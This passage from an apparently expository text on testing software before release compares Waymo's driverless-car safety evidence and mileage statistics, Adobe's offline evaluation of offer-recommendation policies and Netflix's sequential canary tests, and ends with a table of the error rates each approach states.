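The software that drives a car is also a policy, and each new version is a candidate. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the driverless taxi company Waymo lists three kinds of testing: simulation, closed tracks and public roads. Simulation can cover many situations cheaply. On a track, engineers can stage dangerous situations without endangering the public. Driving on public roads can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate.

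*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a readiness review based on performance metrics. Waymo checks those metrics during testing and after deployment so it can respond if a car falls short. Its guiding principle is the "avoidance of unreasonable risk", and Waymo goes ahead when its methods "support a determination of readiness". People must therefore decide how much risk is reasonable and whether the combined evidence is good enough.

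#### How many miles a road test needs

About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven, a commonly used figure for US roads. If a driverless car had the same death rate, its chance of driving m miles without a death would be roughly

e^( −1.09 × m ÷ 100,000,000 )

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives m = ln(20) × 100,000,000 ÷ 1.09, or about 275 million miles. A developer would need that many miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the car's death rate is no higher than the human one. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 200 miles a day would take almost four years to drive that far.

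Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads by late 2020, after 11 years of testing. Even with no deaths, 20 million miles could show only that the death rate was below about 15 per 100 million miles, or 14 times the human rate. For most of those miles, a trained operator sat at the wheel and could take over, so they are evidence about the software and the operator together.

A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing the 275-million-mile test, which allows no deaths. To have an 80% chance of showing that such a car is safer than human drivers, a developer would need a test that allowed some deaths and covered about 1.8 billion miles. If the car were only 20% safer than human drivers, the test would need to cover roughly 13 billion miles.

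The software would also change many times over such distances. Adding up the miles from every version gives evidence about their average safety, but a new version could be much worse than that average. Restarting the count after each update would make the test impossible to finish.

#### What the substitutes assume

Counting injuries instead of deaths shortens the test. If injuries are 100 times as common as deaths, a car with half the human injury rate needs about 18 million test miles instead of 1.8 billion. But the result is evidence about deaths only if injuries are no more likely to be fatal than in crashes with human drivers. A car that causes half as many injuries, each three times as likely to be fatal, causes 50% more deaths.

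A fair comparison with human drivers also has to match the roads, the conditions and the definition of a crash. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, whereas a company's driverless cars can record every contact, which makes the driverless cars look worse. Driving mostly in good weather on familiar streets makes them look better.

Simulation can include deaths, but only in situations that the simulator reproduces well. Suppose those situations account for 90% of deaths, and a new version halves deaths in them but makes all other situations six times as deadly. The simulator would show deaths falling by half, although the true number would rise by 5%.

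Recorded drives don't fully solve this problem. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one, the recorded car behind won't slow down in response, so the simulator has to predict what its driver would have done. EUROCONTROL faced a similar difficulty with pilots who had already responded to TCAS.

Developers can also search for failures directly. In *adaptive stress testing*, a reinforcement learning program looks for the most likely ways a system could fail. Researchers first used it on aircraft collision avoidance and have since extended it to driverless cars. It can find faults that random simulations would miss, but it can't by itself estimate how often they occur, because it searches for bad cases. If engineers fix a fault and rerun the same scenario, a pass shows only that the fix works in that scenario. They need new scenarios to check that the fix hasn't caused failures elsewhere.

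### Online services

Online businesses often have far more records than hospitals do, as the text-message data in the SNPL study showed. They can also run experiments on their users that doctors can't run on patients.

#### Adobe's recommendation policies

Researchers at Adobe have developed policies that choose which offer to show each visitor to a website. Theocharous and colleagues used records from two banks. The larger dataset covered 4 million visits and 12 possible offers. In about 250,000 of those visits, the bank had chosen the offer at random, so every offer had a known chance of appearing, which importance weighting requires.

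Each candidate showed its preferred offer 90% of the time and otherwise picked one of the others at random. With 12 offers, the average squared weight per visit is about 9.7, so the 250,000 visits with random offers would be about as informative as 26,000 visits under the candidate itself. That is still plenty of data for many purposes, and a hospital could hardly collect as much by giving 250,000 patients random doses.

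The program produced a candidate by training a series of policies, computing a lower confidence bound on each one's performance from a validation file, and keeping the best. It then evaluated that policy on a separate test file. This follows the two-stage pattern, but without a fixed pass mark. The program instead produced a "risk plot" of the guaranteed performance at many confidence levels, so a manager who chooses the level after seeing the plot can make almost any policy pass.

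The choice of measure also mattered. Theocharous and colleagues argue that clicks per visitor measure long-term value better than clicks per visit. For example, one policy might bring in 100 visitors once each and get 10 clicks in total, while another brings in 100 visitors four times each and gets 20 clicks. The second policy gets twice as many clicks per visitor, but a test based on clicks per visit would reject it because its rate is 5% rather than 10%.

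They tested repeated updates by running DAEDALUS2 in a simulator built from the records of a large company's website, with δ = 0.05 for each update. They give the limit on the error rate over k updates as kδ, which supports the view that the 2δ in the 2015 paper was a misprint. This growing limit is easier to accept for a website than for a hospital, because a bad policy on a website mostly loses clicks until someone replaces it.

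Records can also go out of date quickly. On a hotel and entertainment company's website, the estimated share of visits with a click under a new policy fell from 10% to almost zero within days, then recovered. A forecast of the next result had a typical error of 0.025, compared with 0.036 for an average of all past results. But Theocharous and colleagues say that it is infeasible in general to give such forecasts a high-confidence guarantee. They treat tests on old records as a step before *A/B testing*, in which a company gives the new policy to randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest.

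#### Staged releases at Netflix

At Netflix, engineers write the candidates, which are new versions of the company's software. A *canary test* runs a new version under real working conditions to catch defects before a full release. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) presents tests that engineers can check continuously, and demonstrates them in two case studies at Netflix.

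Like the betting test described earlier, these are sequential tests, so frequent checking doesn't raise the error rate. They compare whole distributions, not just averages. Suppose the old version answers every request in 100 milliseconds, while the new one answers 95% of requests in 90 milliseconds and the rest in 290. Comparing averages would miss that one request in 20 now takes almost three times as long, because the average is still 100 milliseconds.

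The method limits the probability of *false detection*, or raising an alarm about a harmless release, whereas a safety test limits the probability of approving a harmful one. The method lets a release continue unless the evidence against it becomes strong, and its stated error rate doesn't limit how often harmful releases get through.

That makes sense when engineers can detect harm quickly and reverse it. In the earlier monitoring example, the alarm took about 800 cases on average to go off when the harm rate was twice the limit. A service that handled 100 requests a second in its canary test would reach 800 in eight seconds. If the test used only a small share of the service's traffic, few users would notice the fault.

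Small losses are harder to catch, and they can add up, as with bio-creep in medical software. Fifty releases that each slow the service by 0.1% would together slow it by about 5%.

### Which cases state an error rate

Adobe's algorithm and Netflix's tests state an error rate for the decision itself, though for opposite mistakes. The other cases leave more to judgment.

| Case | Stated error rate | What decides |
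|---|---|---|
| Adobe's repeated updates | At most a 5% chance per update of accepting a policy below the floor, approximate in practice | A confidence bound |
| Netflix's releases | A limit on false alarms about harmless releases | A sequential test |
| ACAS Xa in Europe | A 95% confidence target for comparisons, not always met | Experts and regulators |
| Waymo's cars | No single rate in the readiness principle | A readiness review |
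| Planned updates to medical software | Tests and pass marks in each plan, but no FDA limit over all updates | The maker's tests, under a plan the FDA has authorised |
| Releases of AI models such as GPT-6.1 Astra | None in OpenAI's account of its decision | The company's judgment |

Formal error rates are easiest to state where mistakes are easy to reverse, because those settings usually also produce plenty of data. In aviation, a formal error rate δ for the whole decision would probably add little. The simulated encounters are equivalent to 30 billion flight hours, so chance matters much less than whether they resemble real encounters. Driverless cars have the same problem with simulated traffic.

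Developers in these fields could still apply the two-stage pattern by using two simulators. One team could tune the software with its own simulator, while another built a second simulator from different records and used it only to test the finished version. EUROCONTROL's work on ACAS Xa came fairly close to this. The second simulator could still be wrong, but the software would be less likely to pass by exploiting mistakes in the first.
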